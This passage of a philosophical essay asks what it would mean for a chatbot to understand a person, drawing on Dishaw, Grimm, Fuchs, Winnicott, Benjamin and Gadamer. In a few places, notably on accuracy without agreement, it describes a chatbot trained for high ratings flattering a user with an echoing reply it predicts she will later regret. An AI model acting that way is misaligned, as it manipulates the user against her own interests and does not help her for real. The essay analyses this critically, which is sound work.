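Most people whose sister forgot their birthday worry that she doesn't really care about them, but if a chatbot told the woman that she had this worry, she might well feel that it had understood her. Researchers who study first impressions therefore separate two kinds of accuracy. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, Latif, Human and colleagues (2021) define normative accuracy as correctly perceiving how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as correctly perceiving how they differ from the average person. As *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out, an observer can seem accurate about an individual just by knowing what people are usually like.

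To separate accuracy about an individual from accuracy about people in general, Latif and colleagues showed observers short video clips of 105 students and asked them to rate each student's personality. They compared these ratings with the students' own, averaged where possible with ratings from family and friends. For each trait, they calculated how far the student differed from the average student, and an observer had distinctive accuracy only if their ratings tracked these differences. They note that the average profile is usually flattering, so a chatbot that rated everybody favorably would be right fairly often without knowing anything about them as individuals.

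The same method would work for what-if questions. Suppose the average person would rate their anger at 6 out of 7 if their sister forgot their birthday, and at 3 if she called a day late. This woman would rate hers at 6 in both cases. A chatbot that predicts 6 and 3 is right about the forgotten birthday but has shown no knowledge of her. Only the late call tests whether the chatbot knows her, because her answer there differs from the average person's.

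If a user accepts everything the chatbot suggests, researchers could mix its suggestion to her with ones it had made to other people in similar quarrels, remove the identifying details, and ask her which fits best. If she picked her own no more often than chance, her original sense of recognition would be little evidence that the suggestion was accurate. Before showing her the chatbot's guess, they could also ask her to write down what else was bothering her.

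Sotala's first example passes something like this last test. He had already made the connection to fusion in his earlier essays, so Claude could not have talked him into it. In this respect it is better evidence than the new connections he considers more impressive. But we would still need to know how often Claude mentions fusion to people who are describing something else, since anxiety about a hot stove is the kind of thing the therapy deals with. The earlier essays may also have been in Claude's training data.

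Sotala's other examples are weaker. Claude proposed both the argument about new connections and the image of the landmarks, and Sotala found on reflection that the argument made sense. He therefore came to trust such moments partly by having one. He also quotes a reply in which Claude noted "frustration and exhaustion" in his remark that there was no point. He admits that a programmer could have written this reply into a 1960s chatbot, but it still relieved him. He discloses that he consults for a company that offers chatbot coaching, though he notes that Claude could count as its competitor.

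At most, the argument shows that a chatbot has located an idea. A stranger who read the essay could do that without knowing why Sotala cares about the subject or how he would take criticism of it. To find out whether a chatbot has a model of the person, one has to test it on questions like these about him.

### Tests for comprehension

If understanding someone means having an accurate, usable model of her, a machine that understands the woman should be able to do the following.

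1. It should predict her reactions better than someone who knew only how people in her position usually react. The situation alone is often enough for a good prediction. Newen observes that we can predict what a stranger in the queue at a self-service restaurant will do next from how such restaurants work. The useful questions are those on which she differs from others in the same situation.

2. It should give correct answers about changed circumstances, including changes that would make no difference to her. Since nobody can observe what she would have done if her sister had called a day late, the best check is to record a prediction and wait for something similar to happen. Asking her is easier but less reliable, because people are often wrong about how things work even when they feel sure, and that may include themselves.

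3. When she corrects it, it should revise the right things. If she explains that her sister forgets everyone's birthday but remembered their brother's, the system should change its view of why she is hurt and what would help. Its view of why she kept quiet at work can stay as it was. Apologising and adding a note to a file would not be enough. Nor would giving way to every protest, since a model that changes whenever she objects is tracking her latest message rather than her.

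4. It should be able to use the model when it replies. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, defines understanding a subject as being able to extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about that subject. A filing cabinet full of notes about the woman does not meet this condition. One way to test a chatbot is to alter the notes. If they recorded that she had skipped her sister's birthday dinner instead of driving four hours to it, a system that understood her should see the quarrel differently, and not just leave out the sentence about the drive.

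Passing any of these four tests is harder than making someone feel understood, and many people would fail them if asked about their own friends. Researchers have begun to measure how well current AI systems do on tests of this kind.

### Accuracy without agreement

None of these tests requires the system to agree with the woman. An accurate model of her includes her belief that her sister is selfish, whether or not the belief is true. A good mediator can understand both sisters, which would be impossible if understanding them meant accepting both sides of the story.

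An accurate model may contradict what the woman believes about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who object to relying on people's own perspectives because these often hide the deeper sources of their behaviour, including motives they don't acknowledge. If the woman sincerely blames the birthday but is mainly angry about how her sister treated their mother, a model that leaves out the mother is wrong, even if the woman prefers it.

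A system that never challenges her could therefore still understand her. But its replies would give her little reason to think its model of her was accurate, because a system that always agrees could send much the same replies without knowing anything about her. To find out, someone would have to ask it questions it can't answer by agreeing, such as what she will probably do at Christmas.

A system can also have a good model of a person and reply badly, because the model predicts how she will react to a reply but does not determine what the reply is meant to achieve. Suppose the system correctly predicts that within a month she will regret cutting off her sister, and also that tonight she would rate the echoing reply higher than the reframing one. If its designers trained it to get high ratings, it may send the echoing reply. Predicting her ratings is part of modeling her accurately, so a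 more accurate model could make the system better at flattering her. On this view, the system understands her and still replies badly, much as a swindler can understand the person he cheats. The philosopher Dishaw objects that such a model can miss what people want when they want to be understood.

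## The view that understanding means grasping a person's reasons from the inside

People who want to be understood usually want someone to see why their actions make sense to them. Dishaw (2024), in *Being Understood*, argues that they may not get this from an accurate explanation of their behaviour, or from complete agreement. His argument is about understanding particular decisions, feelings and beliefs. He leaves aside what it would take to understand a whole person, though he thinks an account of that will have to build on an account of these particular cases.

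### Ava and Mia

Ava has decided to leave a good job where she has worked for twenty years and has many close ties. She tells her spouse, Mia, who believes her and says, "Noted." Ava explains that the work has become dull and repetitive, and that she fears she isn't making any difference in the world. She tries to say exactly what is dull about it, and concludes that leaving is the right thing to do. Mia accepts each statement as it comes.

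Mia has done nothing wrong by the standards that philosophers usually apply to what people think about each other. Recent work concentrates on belief. In one well-known example, Alfred, who has been sober for eight months, comes home from a reception with a wine stain because somebody spilled a glass on him. His spouse, Louis, concludes that he has been drinking and doesn't believe his denial. Louis arguably wrongs Alfred twice, by thinking badly of him and by refusing to take his word. Mia does neither, since everything she believes about Ava is something Ava told her.

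Still, Ava may well feel as lonely as she did before she spoke. Dishaw finds this puzzling at first, since people usually feel estranged from those they disagree with, such as a former spouse who is fighting them for custody of a child, and Ava and Mia don't disagree about anything. He thinks Ava still feels lonely because she wanted Mia to understand her, but Mia only believed her and didn't try to see the decision from Ava's perspective.

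The example doesn't depend on Mia being cold. If she took Ava's hand and said with real warmth that it sounded awful and that of course Ava should go, Ava would feel better. But if Mia had no idea how dullness could outweigh twenty years of friendships and was just taking Ava's word for it, Ava would still lack something she had hoped for, though she might take longer to notice.

### The mid-life crisis

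In a second version of the story, Mia says, "I totally get it: you're having a mid-life crisis!" She adds that people around Ava's age tend to be less satisfied with their lives and often feel the need for a big change. Suppose Mia is right and knows the psychology in enough detail to say whether Ava would have quit after ten years in the job instead of twenty, or if she had been single, or if it had been summer. Mia would then pass Hills's test of answering what-if questions, and Dishaw agrees that she understands why Ava is quitting. Yet Ava could reasonably complain that Mia isn't trying to understand *her*.

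He explains the complaint by distinguishing two kinds of reason. An explanatory reason is any fact that helps to cause a decision, and Ava's age may be one. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person sees as counting in favour of the decision. Ava's motivating reasons are that the work is dull and does no good. She never thought, "People my age tend to want a change, so I'll resign." Motivating reasons also help to explain what people do, but many correct explanations leave them out. Mia's lecture on mid-life did not satisfy Ava, so wanting to be understood must involve more than wanting others to know why one acts as one does.

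A defender of the accurate-model view can answer that Mia's model is merely incomplete, and that it would predict Ava better if it included her motivating reasons. It would show, for instance, that Ava might stay if her employer moved her to more useful work. This answer is good but limited. Suppose Mia adds the information that Ava finds her work dull and pointless. Mia already knew that in the first version of the story, because Ava had told her, and it didn't help.

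### Whether one has to agree

Stephen Grimm compares understanding to reading a map of how things depend on one another, but he thinks people call for a further kind of understanding. *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) describes both kinds. The first is grasping structure, as in reading a map, and for a person this means seeing how her beliefs and desires fit together. But we might see this and still be baffled that anyone could want what she wants. To overcome that, Grimm thinks, we ourselves have to recognise her goal as desirable or worth choosing. He calls this understanding-as-taking-to-be-good.

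Grimm was writing about actions and their goals. Dishaw extends the idea to feelings and beliefs by putting it in terms of reasons. If someone buys a surprise present to make a friend happy, the friend's happiness is both the goal and the reason. On the extended view, Mia understands Ava only if Mia thinks the job's dullness and pointlessness really justify leaving. She also has to judge this for herself, not just take Ava's word for it.

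The first objection is that, on this view, we could not understand people we deeply disagree with about what matters. In politics, those are the people we most need to understand, because understanding them helps us live with the disagreement without simply trying to overpower them.

In *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, Grimm (2017) discusses a television programme in which the classicist Mary Beard walks through the ruins of Ephesus, a centre of the Roman slave trade. Beard says that to "understand rather than just deplore" what happened there, we have to get into the mindset of the buyers. She guesses that they thought they were doing their shopping. They wanted a gardener, or a tutor for their child, and they worried about being cheated. We can see the point of finding a good tutor without approving of slavery. Grimm also allows, in a passage that Dishaw quotes, that a strange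 goal can come to make sense as an instance of a more basic one that we think worth caring about.

This reply lets Grimm say that we can understand the buyers up to a point. But it doesn't explain how buying a human being could have seemed an ordinary way to get a tutor, which is the hardest thing to understand about them.

The second objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on two people disagreeing. Dishaw describes a young scholar who has concluded, after careful thought, that they ought to spend June with their family. But they can't help thinking about how much work they could get done if they stayed at the university, so by May they still haven't decided. They don't even think the work is a good reason to hesitate, since they could do all of it later in the summer.

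This scholar might badly want someone to understand the indecision. They wouldn't want to hear that it is justified, because they don't believe it is. A friend who insisted it was would have misunderstood them. So it must be possible to understand a person's reasons without thinking they are good.

### Seeing the force of a reason

Dishaw proposes that to understand someone's decision or feeling is to understand why she has it by *seeing* her motivating reasons as justifying it, whether or not one believes they do. This keeps part of Grimm's view but drops the demand for agreement.

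Seeing something in this sense goes beyond believing it. A gallery visitor can believe a label saying that a painting represents the horrors of war without being able to see the horrors in it. A student can accept a teacher's word that an argument is valid and still not see how the conclusion follows. People can also see something without believing it. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight.

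A wise mentor could therefore understand the young scholar. The mentor was once driven by professional ambition and no longer thinks it so important, but remembers how it felt when a month of work seemed to matter more than anything else. The scholar's reasons look good from that remembered point of view, though the mentor knows they aren't. The same ability might help someone understand a political opponent. Dishaw claims only that this is possible in principle, and a given person may be unable to enter some outlooks however hard she tries.

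Both versions of Mia fail by this standard. In the first, she believes that Ava has good reasons but doesn't see them as good, and in the second, she ignores them.

The account is less clear about people who are wrong about themselves. The woman in the earlier example blames the forgotten birthday but is mostly angry about how her sister treated their mother. Dishaw says that people want others to represent them in a way they can recognise as their own. If a friend asks whether this is really about her mother, and the woman goes quiet and then says yes, she has recognised a reason she hadn't given. So this kind of understanding can involve suggesting a reason to the person. If the woman sincerely denied it for the rest of her life, it would be hard to say whether the friend had understood her or had only explained her, as Mia explained Ava.

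### Why agreement can leave a person alone

When Mia believes whatever Ava says, Mia's beliefs about Ava depend entirely on Ava's beliefs about herself. Ava wanted another person to be present to her, but she gets back only what she put in. Dishaw calls this "a roundabout way of being by yourself again." The teenager who felt that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a mirror meant something close to this.

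He thinks that being understood is valuable because the other person has to do the understanding themselves and has to be accurate. Mia can accept a fact about Ava on Ava's word, but to understand Ava, she has to see the force of Ava's reasons herself, and if she gets Ava wrong, she hasn't understood her.

Accuracy and thinking for oneself are each insufficient without the other. Mia's deference gave Ava only accuracy. Suppose that Ava's mother has come up with her own false theory that Ava is leaving because a colleague insulted her. The mother is thinking for herself, but she is wrong about Ava's reasons, and Ava could feel quite alone while her mother sympathised about the colleague.

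Dishaw regards being understood as a way of being with another person, worth having for its own sake. Being understood matters to Ava herself, whereas understanding in science is mainly the scientist's achievement and makes no difference to things like the tides.

On this point he disagrees with those who think it is enough to be responded to well. If Mia were warm but merely deferential and still made Ava feel understood, Ava would be mistaken and would lack a good she thought she had.

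### Chatbots and the two Mias

Dishaw writes only about people, so applying his account to chatbots is an inference. Two of the four replies that a chatbot might give to the woman with the forgotten birthday resemble Mia's.

The echoing reply says that it must hurt and that it makes sense not to want to speak to her sister. It is much like the first Mia's reply, but more polite. By saying "it makes sense", the chatbot claims that her reasons justify what she plans to do. But if it would have said so whatever her reasons were, it has deferred to her and repeated her own opinion.

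The explaining reply, that siblings often keep track of who makes an effort for whom, resembles the second Mia's in offering a general tendency. But the woman may well be angry because she is always the one who makes the effort, whereas nobody quits a job because people her age tend to. If she reads the reply and thinks "yes, that's it," the chatbot has named one of her motivating reasons, even if by luck.

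The reply that mentions her four-hour drive to her sister's birthday dinner looks more promising, because the drive is the kind of fact that would matter to her. Whether the chatbot has understood anything still depends on why it mentioned the drive. The suggestion that her sister is struggling gives a reason not to cut her sister off, but someone could offer it whether or not they see why she wants to.

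One way to tell deference from understanding is to offer a reason that doesn't support the decision. Suppose Ava says she is leaving because the work is dull, but she has accepted exactly the same job at the firm across the road. The first Mia would say "Noted." Anyone trying to see the dullness as a reason to leave would get stuck and ask what she had missed. Ava might have a good answer, such as that the new firm is a charity. A chatbot that never gets stuck, however badly a user's reasons fit her plans, is probably deferring to her.

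Someone can ask what they have missed without disagreeing. On this view, a system could agree with Ava about everything and still understand her, provided it had worked out for itself how her reasons support what she is doing. A chatbot that never challenges its user might therefore qualify, but not if it only repeats the user's statements and contributes no thinking of its own.

### Could a language model see a reason as a reason?

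The answer depends on what "see" means, and Dishaw's examples point in two directions.

On one reading, to see the dullness of a job as a reason for leaving is to be able to reason from it as Ava would. This means knowing what would strengthen or weaken the reason and how it compares with other considerations. Chatbots at least write as though they can do this. If asked to defend Ava's decision to a sceptical relative, a chatbot might point out that a pay rise wouldn't help, because she never complained about money, but that a transfer to more useful work might. It can also make the case for staying, and so, like the wise mentor, present a reason at its full strength without being committed to it. If seeing a reason this way is an ability of this sort, the account doesn't exclude language models, and we have to test how well a particular system does it.

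On the other reading, seeing is an experience. The stick looks bent to someone, and the mentor remembers feeling the pull of ambition. If a reason has to *appear* good in this way, a system that experiences nothing can't see any reason. It could at most represent the fact that Ava's reasons look good to Ava, which the first Mia already knew.

Dishaw doesn't say which he means. The example of the valid argument favours the first reading, because a teacher checks whether a student sees that a conclusion follows by asking her to find the gap in a similar argument or construct another of the same form, not by asking what it feels like. The mentor's memory of ambition favours the second reading, though it may only show how people usually acquire the ability.

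An argument against Grimm also gives some support to the first reading. Morales-Carbonell takes Grimm to mean that we judge something desirable by recognising that we could desire it ourselves. But we seem to learn what we could desire in much the same way as we learn what others could. To judge whether Sven could want chocolates, we can consider whether he has eaten them before, whether his sister Sara likes them, and whether we can imagine him enjoying them. We can ask the same questions about ourselves. If that is right, much of what Grimm regarded as a special attitude is further grasp of structure, and the accurate-model view already allows that machines might have that.

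The one exception Morales-Carbonell makes is that we might come to understand someone by getting ourselves to desire what she desires, which he doesn't think is a matter of grasping structure. A system that desires nothing couldn't understand someone this way. But the wise mentor doesn't either, because he understands the scholar without still wanting success that badly. Someone who wants to exclude machines has to say that the mentor's *past* desire is essential, and that no amount of information about ambition could replace it.

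### Whether it takes feeling

In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) holds that one kind of understanding requires feeling. She describes empathy as imagining another person's perspective in an emotionally charged way, through which we can directly apprehend that their emotion is intelligible. She calls this humane understanding and thinks it comes only from empathy. To understand the woman's anger in this way, her friend would have to imagine the day passing without a call, feel something in response, and find that anger makes sense from the woman's perspective.

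If Bailey is right, a system without emotions can't have humane understanding. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT has no emotions and suggests that something that had never felt any might be unable to make sense of emotional concepts. But her main question is whether people can empathize with ChatGPT, and she says that whether chatbots can understand our perspective is an open empirical question. Humane understanding is also only one kind of understanding. A chatbot could lack it and still know why the woman is angry and what would make the anger pass.

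The obvious reply to Bailey is that people often understand what they haven't lived through. A priest who has never married can counsel couples wisely, and Currie allows that one can empathize with a grieving person without ever having grieved. The German philosopher Max Scheler held that empathy makes us immediately aware of another's emotion without our having that emotion ourselves. *I Feel You* defends this view against the charge of incoherence. When a man winces, we see that he is in pain without feeling pain ourselves. But Scheler's empathy is itself a kind of feeling, so his view does little to explain how a system that feels nothing could understand a person.

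The priest is not a perfect counterexample either. He has been jealous and lonely, and he has had to share a kitchen. People who understand an experience they never had usually start from one that resembles it. Such cases show that a person can understand an experience without having had it, but they leave open whether someone with no experience at all could.

A language model's training text includes an enormous amount of what people have written about grief and jealousy, far more than the priest could read. Looking at where a system goes wrong would give some evidence about whether so much testimony can replace a little experience. If the system misjudged feelings mainly where people have written little about them, and where a person could manage by drawing on her own life, that would support Bailey. If it did as well as thoughtful people even there, the demand for experience would begin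 to look arbitrary, at least as a condition on judging someone accurately.

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who studies empathy, thinks people want more than to be understood accurately. In the Harvard Thinking podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, she says we want someone who "actually shares our pain or shares our joy," and that a chatbot "doesn't know what it is to suffer." In her team's studies, people valued identical replies more when they believed a human had written them. She thinks this is because empathy takes time and emotional energy, which people have in limited supply, so someone who gives them to you may be someone you can count on later.

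This plausibly explains why people prize a friend's sympathy above a machine's, but the effort behind a reply is little evidence of its accuracy. A friend who sits up all night with the woman has shown that she cares, but she may still be wrong about why the woman is angry. Shared experience can even mislead. Someone who once fell out with her own sister may say "I know exactly how you feel" and wrongly assume that the woman is angry for the same reasons she was.

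### Bodies, and having something at stake

A more radical position is that only living beings can understand anyone. *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022) is named after a humanoid robot that makes eye contact and tells jokes. Like Currie, Fuchs mainly asks whether people can understand machines, and he thinks they can't, because a machine has no feelings or intentions to understand. But he bases this on an account of how people understand each other, and if that account is right, a machine can't understand us either.

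Fuchs distinguishes empathic understanding, which is grasping what others feel from their faces, gestures and voices, from semantic understanding, which is grasping what they say. In his view, even semantic understanding involves feeling. When a friend says, "Give me the hammer, please," the listener connects the words with what he knows about hammers, grasps what his friend wants, and has a bodily sense of how to pick up a hammer and pass it over. Together these give him a feeling of familiarity and of having understood. Fuchs thinks that this feeling is the mark of understanding and that handing over the hammer is only a consequence of it. The listener is also aware that his friend is addressing him and expects him to understand, so each is a "you" to the other.

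Fuchs argues that we can understand each other like this because we share a form of life. We are born, grow up, need air, food and warmth, sleep, and die, and we interpret everything people say against this background. Feelings also come from having a living body. Such a body has to keep its internal state within narrow limits or die, and an animal experiences its success or failure at this as hunger, pain and relief. A machine has no concern for its own survival, so nothing can be good or bad for it or have meaning for it.

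Some of Fuchs's supporting evidence is out of date. Writing shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he says AI systems fail on questions such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. This doesn't damage his main argument, since he supposes that future systems will hold any conversation perfectly and says that even they would not understand.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view, in a passage that Fuchs quotes. Dennett thought that comprehension emerges when a system has enough layers of competence, although no single part comprehends anything. Fuchs objects that Dennett defines comprehension as good performance. The objection is fair, but one could equally say that Fuchs defines it as performance accompanied by a feeling. A feeling is an odd choice because, as de Regt pointed out about science, people can feel that they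 understand when they don't. The listener might feel that he understands his friend's request and still hand him a mallet by mistake.

If machines lack a stake in anything, perhaps engineers could give them one. Fuchs discusses a proposal by Man and Damasio for robots with soft tissues that would have to regulate their own condition, as bodies do, though Man and Damasio doubt whether this would produce real feeling. Even if it did, a robot that was anxious about its temperature would have something at stake but might be no closer to understanding why Ava dreads a useless working life. Fuchs can accept this, because he claims only that life is what makes it possible for anything to matter. Having a stake would therefore be at best a precondition for understanding Ava, and most of what that understanding takes would have to come from somewhere else.

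The philosopher John Haugeland put the condition more bluntly, as "giving a damn." *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) reinterprets his early essay on natural language with the help of Heidegger, and concludes that only beings that care and can take responsibility can understand. On Haugeland's view, a system that doesn't care doesn't understand language in the first place. The article therefore criticizes "additive" theories, which treat caring as an extra that could be added to a system that already understood language.

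This holds even for a swindler who understands his victim. He doesn't care about the victim, but he cares about the money and will be sorry if he has misjudged him. A chatbot that misjudges the woman's sister can write an apology, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong.

The best reply is that caring explains why people take trouble to get someone right, and that a system could take the same trouble for other reasons, such as its training. This works if the question is only about accuracy, but it is less convincing against the claim that without caring there is no understanding at all, accurate or not. Anyone who makes that claim, though, has to explain what a chatbot is doing when it correctly works out that a pay rise won't keep Ava in her job, since this achieves much of what understanding would.

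Fuchs is most worried about psychotherapy. He cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who reported bonds with it similar to those patients form in face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. They knew it wasn't a person, yet they agreed, for example, that it cared about them even when they did things it disapproved of. Fuchs writes of such a patient, "He may feel understood, but there is no one who understands him." He adds that no machine can notice the conflicts between what a patient says and does. This second claim is about ability, and it could turn out to be false even if he is right that no one is there.

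### A lower standard

One could also use a minimal standard, on which understanding someone means appreciating her perspective as valid, seeing its point and taking it seriously. This doesn't require sharing her perspective, approving of it, or having felt what she feels. Understanding then comes in degrees. The woman can expect a stranger to see why a forgotten birthday hurts, and a close friend to see why it hurts her so much this year. An advantage of this standard is that opponents can nearly always meet it if they make an effort and keep talking.

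Even minimal understanding involves treating the other person as someone with a point of view, and not only as a thing whose behaviour one wants to predict. A chatbot's ability to state the point of almost any outlook on request does not by itself show that it does this. People do it through empathy, at first at least, and they experience others as having minds long before they can describe anyone's outlook. Bailey's view also raised the question of whether a system without empathy can do it by another route, so requiring less agreement between two people doesn't settle how much feeling is needed for understanding.

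Suppose it takes none, and a chatbot has worked out for itself how Ava's reasons support her decision. It would meet Dishaw's conditions for understanding her, if "seeing" is read as an ability. It might still not give her what he thinks makes being understood valuable, which is a place in another person's thoughts. If nobody is there to think about her, Ava has been understood but is still alone. Some psychoanalysts would say she hasn't even been understood, because that takes a separate person who can resist her.

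## The view that only someone who can resist you can understand you

If the woman whose sister forgot her birthday wrote the whole story in a diary, nobody would think the diary understood her, even though it contained her exact words. On a view that comes mainly from psychoanalysis and the philosophy of dialogue, a chatbot that always goes along with her is just an elaborate diary. To be understood, she needs someone separate from her who can disagree with her or misread her, and whom she can then correct.

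Most people have found this view appealing. Encouragement, for example, means more from a friend who has sometimes told you to drop a bad idea. But the thinkers behind the view want different things from the person who can resist you, and one of them would probably have disliked a chatbot that argues.

### Winnicott on surviving an attack

The English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott (1969), in *The Use of an Object*, distinguishes relating to an object from using one. In psychoanalysis, an "object" is usually a person, considered as the target of someone else's feelings. I can relate to someone who is mostly "a bundle of projections", filled in from my own wishes and fears. To use someone, by which Winnicott doesn't mean exploiting them, I have to accept that they exist independently of me, in a world we share. He pictures two babies at the breast, one feeding on its own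 projections and the other on a woman's milk.

In his view, nobody is born able to use an object, and some adults still can't. A baby develops the ability in steps. It first relates to its mother, then begins to find her instead of inventing her, and then destroys her in fantasy, perhaps while actually biting her. If she survives, the baby has met something its fantasies don't control. It can then love her as a real person and get something from her that it didn't put there.

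"Survive" mainly means "not retaliate". A mother who turns moralistic when her baby bites has not survived in this sense. Psychoanalysts must also survive attacks from patients, who sometimes attack by manipulating them into technical mistakes. Winnicott thinks an analyst who became retaliatory during this phase would do more harm than one who died.

A patient who never gets this far is using the analyst as a projection of part of himself. He may enjoy the sessions, but he is really analysing himself and won't fundamentally change. Winnicott describes treatments in which the analyst colludes for years with a patient's need to seem less disturbed than he is. Everyone is pleased, but the analysis never ends. Critics of companion chatbots fear something similar. But Winnicott was writing about severely disturbed patients, and he says many others arrive already able to use people.

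His paper is about experiencing another person as real, so applying it to being understood takes an extra step. If the woman has invented her listener, any understanding she finds in that listener is her own. Weizenbaum suspected this was happening when people felt ELIZA understood them.

Winnicott is hard to cite in favour of argumentative chatbots, because surviving an attack is different from contradicting the attacker. He says that the changes he describes don't depend on the analyst's interpretations. An interpretation offered during an attack can look like self-defence, so it is better to wait. He was appalled at how much change his own need to interpret had prevented, and he came to think that he interpreted mainly to show patients the limits of his understanding. If the woman is raging at the chatbot, a new theory about her sister may be the wrong response.

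A chatbot survives attack in the sense that a user can insult it all night and it will be just as polite in the morning. But Winnicott says he needs the word "destruction" because the object is liable not to survive. The mother's staying means something partly because she could have slapped the baby or walked out, whereas a chatbot stays patient without effort or sacrifice.

In another way, chatbots often fail his test. Suppose the chatbot suggests that her sister may be struggling, and the woman calls this ridiculous. If the chatbot apologises and drops the suggestion, what she attacked has not survived. A chatbot that came closer to surviving would let her be angry without arguing or grovelling, and the next day it would still treat the suggestion as worth considering.

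### Recognition and breakdown

The American psychoanalyst Jessica Benjamin combined Winnicott's idea with an older one from Hegel. In Hegel's story, as Magee (2026) retells it in *Geist in the Machine*, a person becomes fully self-conscious only by meeting another consciousness that recognises them. The two struggle, and one becomes the master and the other the servant. The master still wants recognition, but only the servant is left to give it, and the master regards the servant as beneath him. One possible lesson is that recognition is worth most when it comes from someone who was free to withhold it.

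*Benjamin's Analytic Third (2019)*, a presentation of Benjamin's work, describes what she calls the paradox of recognition, a conflict between the need to assert oneself and the longing for connection. The woman wants to be right about her sister, and she wants somebody else to see that she is right. If she completely controls what her listener thinks, the listener is no longer a separate person who can see that.

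Benjamin thinks people never permanently resolve this conflict. In a passage from 2000 quoted in notes by psrigyan, she says that the struggle to "reestablish recognition after breakdown" is an unending part of recognition. She also says that "empathy is not enough": even if a therapist steadily recognises the patient, the patient's destructive experiences have to come out in full force during the therapy for that recognition to become sturdy enough to withstand them.

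Between friends, this might happen on a small scale. The woman's friend says something glib about families, the woman snaps at her, and they part badly. The next day the friend rings and says, "I got that wrong. Tell me again." The woman now knows that the friendship can survive her anger, which she could not have learned from a friend who had never made a mistake. A reviewer of Benjamin's later book *Beyond Doer and Done To* describes this kind of growth as "mutual survival". The word "mutual" is hard to apply to chatbots, because after a breakdown with one, only the woman has anything to get over.

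This is a good account of why some relationships feel solid, but recognition and understanding can each occur without the other. Two strangers without a common language can recognise each other as people while having no idea what the other is thinking. The swindler understands his victim but doesn't recognise her in Benjamin's sense, since he treats her as something to manage. People want recognition as well as understanding, and may want recognition more.

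### Letting something count against oneself

Winnicott and Benjamin ask what the listener can withstand, while the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer asked what the listener can learn. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he distinguished three ways of approaching another person. I can treat you as an example of human nature whose behaviour I have learned to predict. I can acknowledge you as a person but claim to know what you mean better than you do, so that I can't really learn from anything you say. Or I can be open to you, which means accepting that some things count against me even when nobody forces me to. Mia's remark that Ava was having a mid-life crisis belongs with the first two.

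For Gadamer, then, the test of a chatbot is whether what the woman says can overturn something it had concluded, not whether it can object to what she says. An agreeable chatbot fails this test even though it changes its answer whenever she wants, because it has no view that her words could count against. If it calls the sister selfish on Monday because the woman is angry, and overwhelmed on Tuesday because the woman has softened, Tuesday's message hasn't corrected it. To be corrected, it would have had to hold a view on Monday and find a reason on Tuesday to give it up. A listener therefore has to be able to resist to some degree in order to be open.

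According to *Being Understood in Empathy*, a 2026 conference abstract that builds on their work, the psychologists Alex Gillespie and Flora Cornish think understanding emerges as people compare their perspectives, rather than being one person's accurate picture of the other's mind. The woman thinks her sister doesn't care about her. Her friend thinks the woman is upset about the missed phone call, and the woman suspects that her friend finds her petty. Either of them could be wrong about what the other thinks, and neither can find out alone. If the friend says, "So you felt forgotten," and the woman says, "No, I'm sick of always being the one who drives," they have compared perspectives and the friend can revise hers.

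The abstract adds a condition it calls reciprocal epistemic accountability. Both people have to respond to each other's interpretations and accept that their own may be incomplete or mistaken. Drawing on the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, it describes a "dialogic space" in which meanings stay open to revision and neither person has the last word. The condition applies to the woman as well as her friend, so she has to accept that she may be wrong about herself. Winnicott would have objected, because he held that "only the patient" has the answers and that the analyst can at most help the patient reach them.

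The dialogical account is most convincing about thoughts that are still forming. If the woman doesn't yet know what she feels, there may be no finished state of mind for her friend to represent accurately, and the friend's questions may help her settle what she feels. The account is less convincing about what makes the result right. Two loyal friends can keep revising their views until they agree that the sister planned the whole thing, whether or not she did. Comparing perspectives also seems to require some accuracy, since the friend can't compare her view with the woman's unless she has the woman's view roughly right. The account may be better at explaining how people come to understand each other than at explaining what understanding is.

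### Whether complete understanding would be a fault

So far, misunderstanding has been a risk that people accept in order to have a real listener. In the tradition of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, too much understanding is itself a danger. As Arman (2026) summarises the idea in *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, another person is always more than I can grasp, and my ethical relation to her depends on this, so trying to understand her totally is already "a kind of conceptual violence".

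This makes more sense as a warning against treating one's account of a person as final than as a claim that knowing someone better wrongs her. A doctor who comes to understand a patient's pain more fully has done nothing wrong. But if a chatbot with two years of notes told the woman how she felt about the birthday before she had said anything, she could reasonably resent it even if it was right, because it had left her no room to feel something else. The warning applies to resistance as well as to agreement, since a listener who insists that she is really angry about her mother, and takes every denial as further proof, is also treating an account of her as final.

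Arman proposes that an empathic system should keep the distance between its interpretation and the user's within a band instead of trying to eliminate it. If the band is too narrow, one party's way of seeing things absorbs the other's, and if it is too wide, they talk past each other. The system has a threshold for how much divergence it will tolerate before it tries to repair the conversation, for example by asking for clarification. After each turn it adjusts the threshold:

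new threshold = old threshold + η × (recent variance of the divergence − target variance)

The number η sets how fast the threshold moves. With η at 0.5, a target of 0.2 and a recent variance of 0.4, the threshold would rise by 0.1. The system therefore becomes more tolerant when the conversation turns erratic and stricter when it settles.

In two computer experiments on a standard collection of written dialogues with added noise, the rule performed no better than a fixed threshold. Arman acknowledges this and offers the rule as a way of thinking about design, not as a working controller. Attempts at repair reduced accuracy when there was little noise, and began to preserve the gist only when there was a lot. The experiments don't show whether a system built this way would understand a person better. Arman also points out that somebody has to decide how much of the user's distinctness to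 preserve, and that users can't judge the result if the company makes that decision out of sight.

### Disagreement that a designer has put there

If resistance matters, a company could build some into its AI system. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) examines this possibility through a thought experiment about a woman called Maya. A system generates news, novels and television series for her alone, and software agents rewrite her colleagues' emails in the tone she likes. She declines a dinner invitation because she has seen nothing that the other guests would have seen. Instead she talks for an hour with Lira, her companion agent, and for the first time that day feels "genuinely heard".

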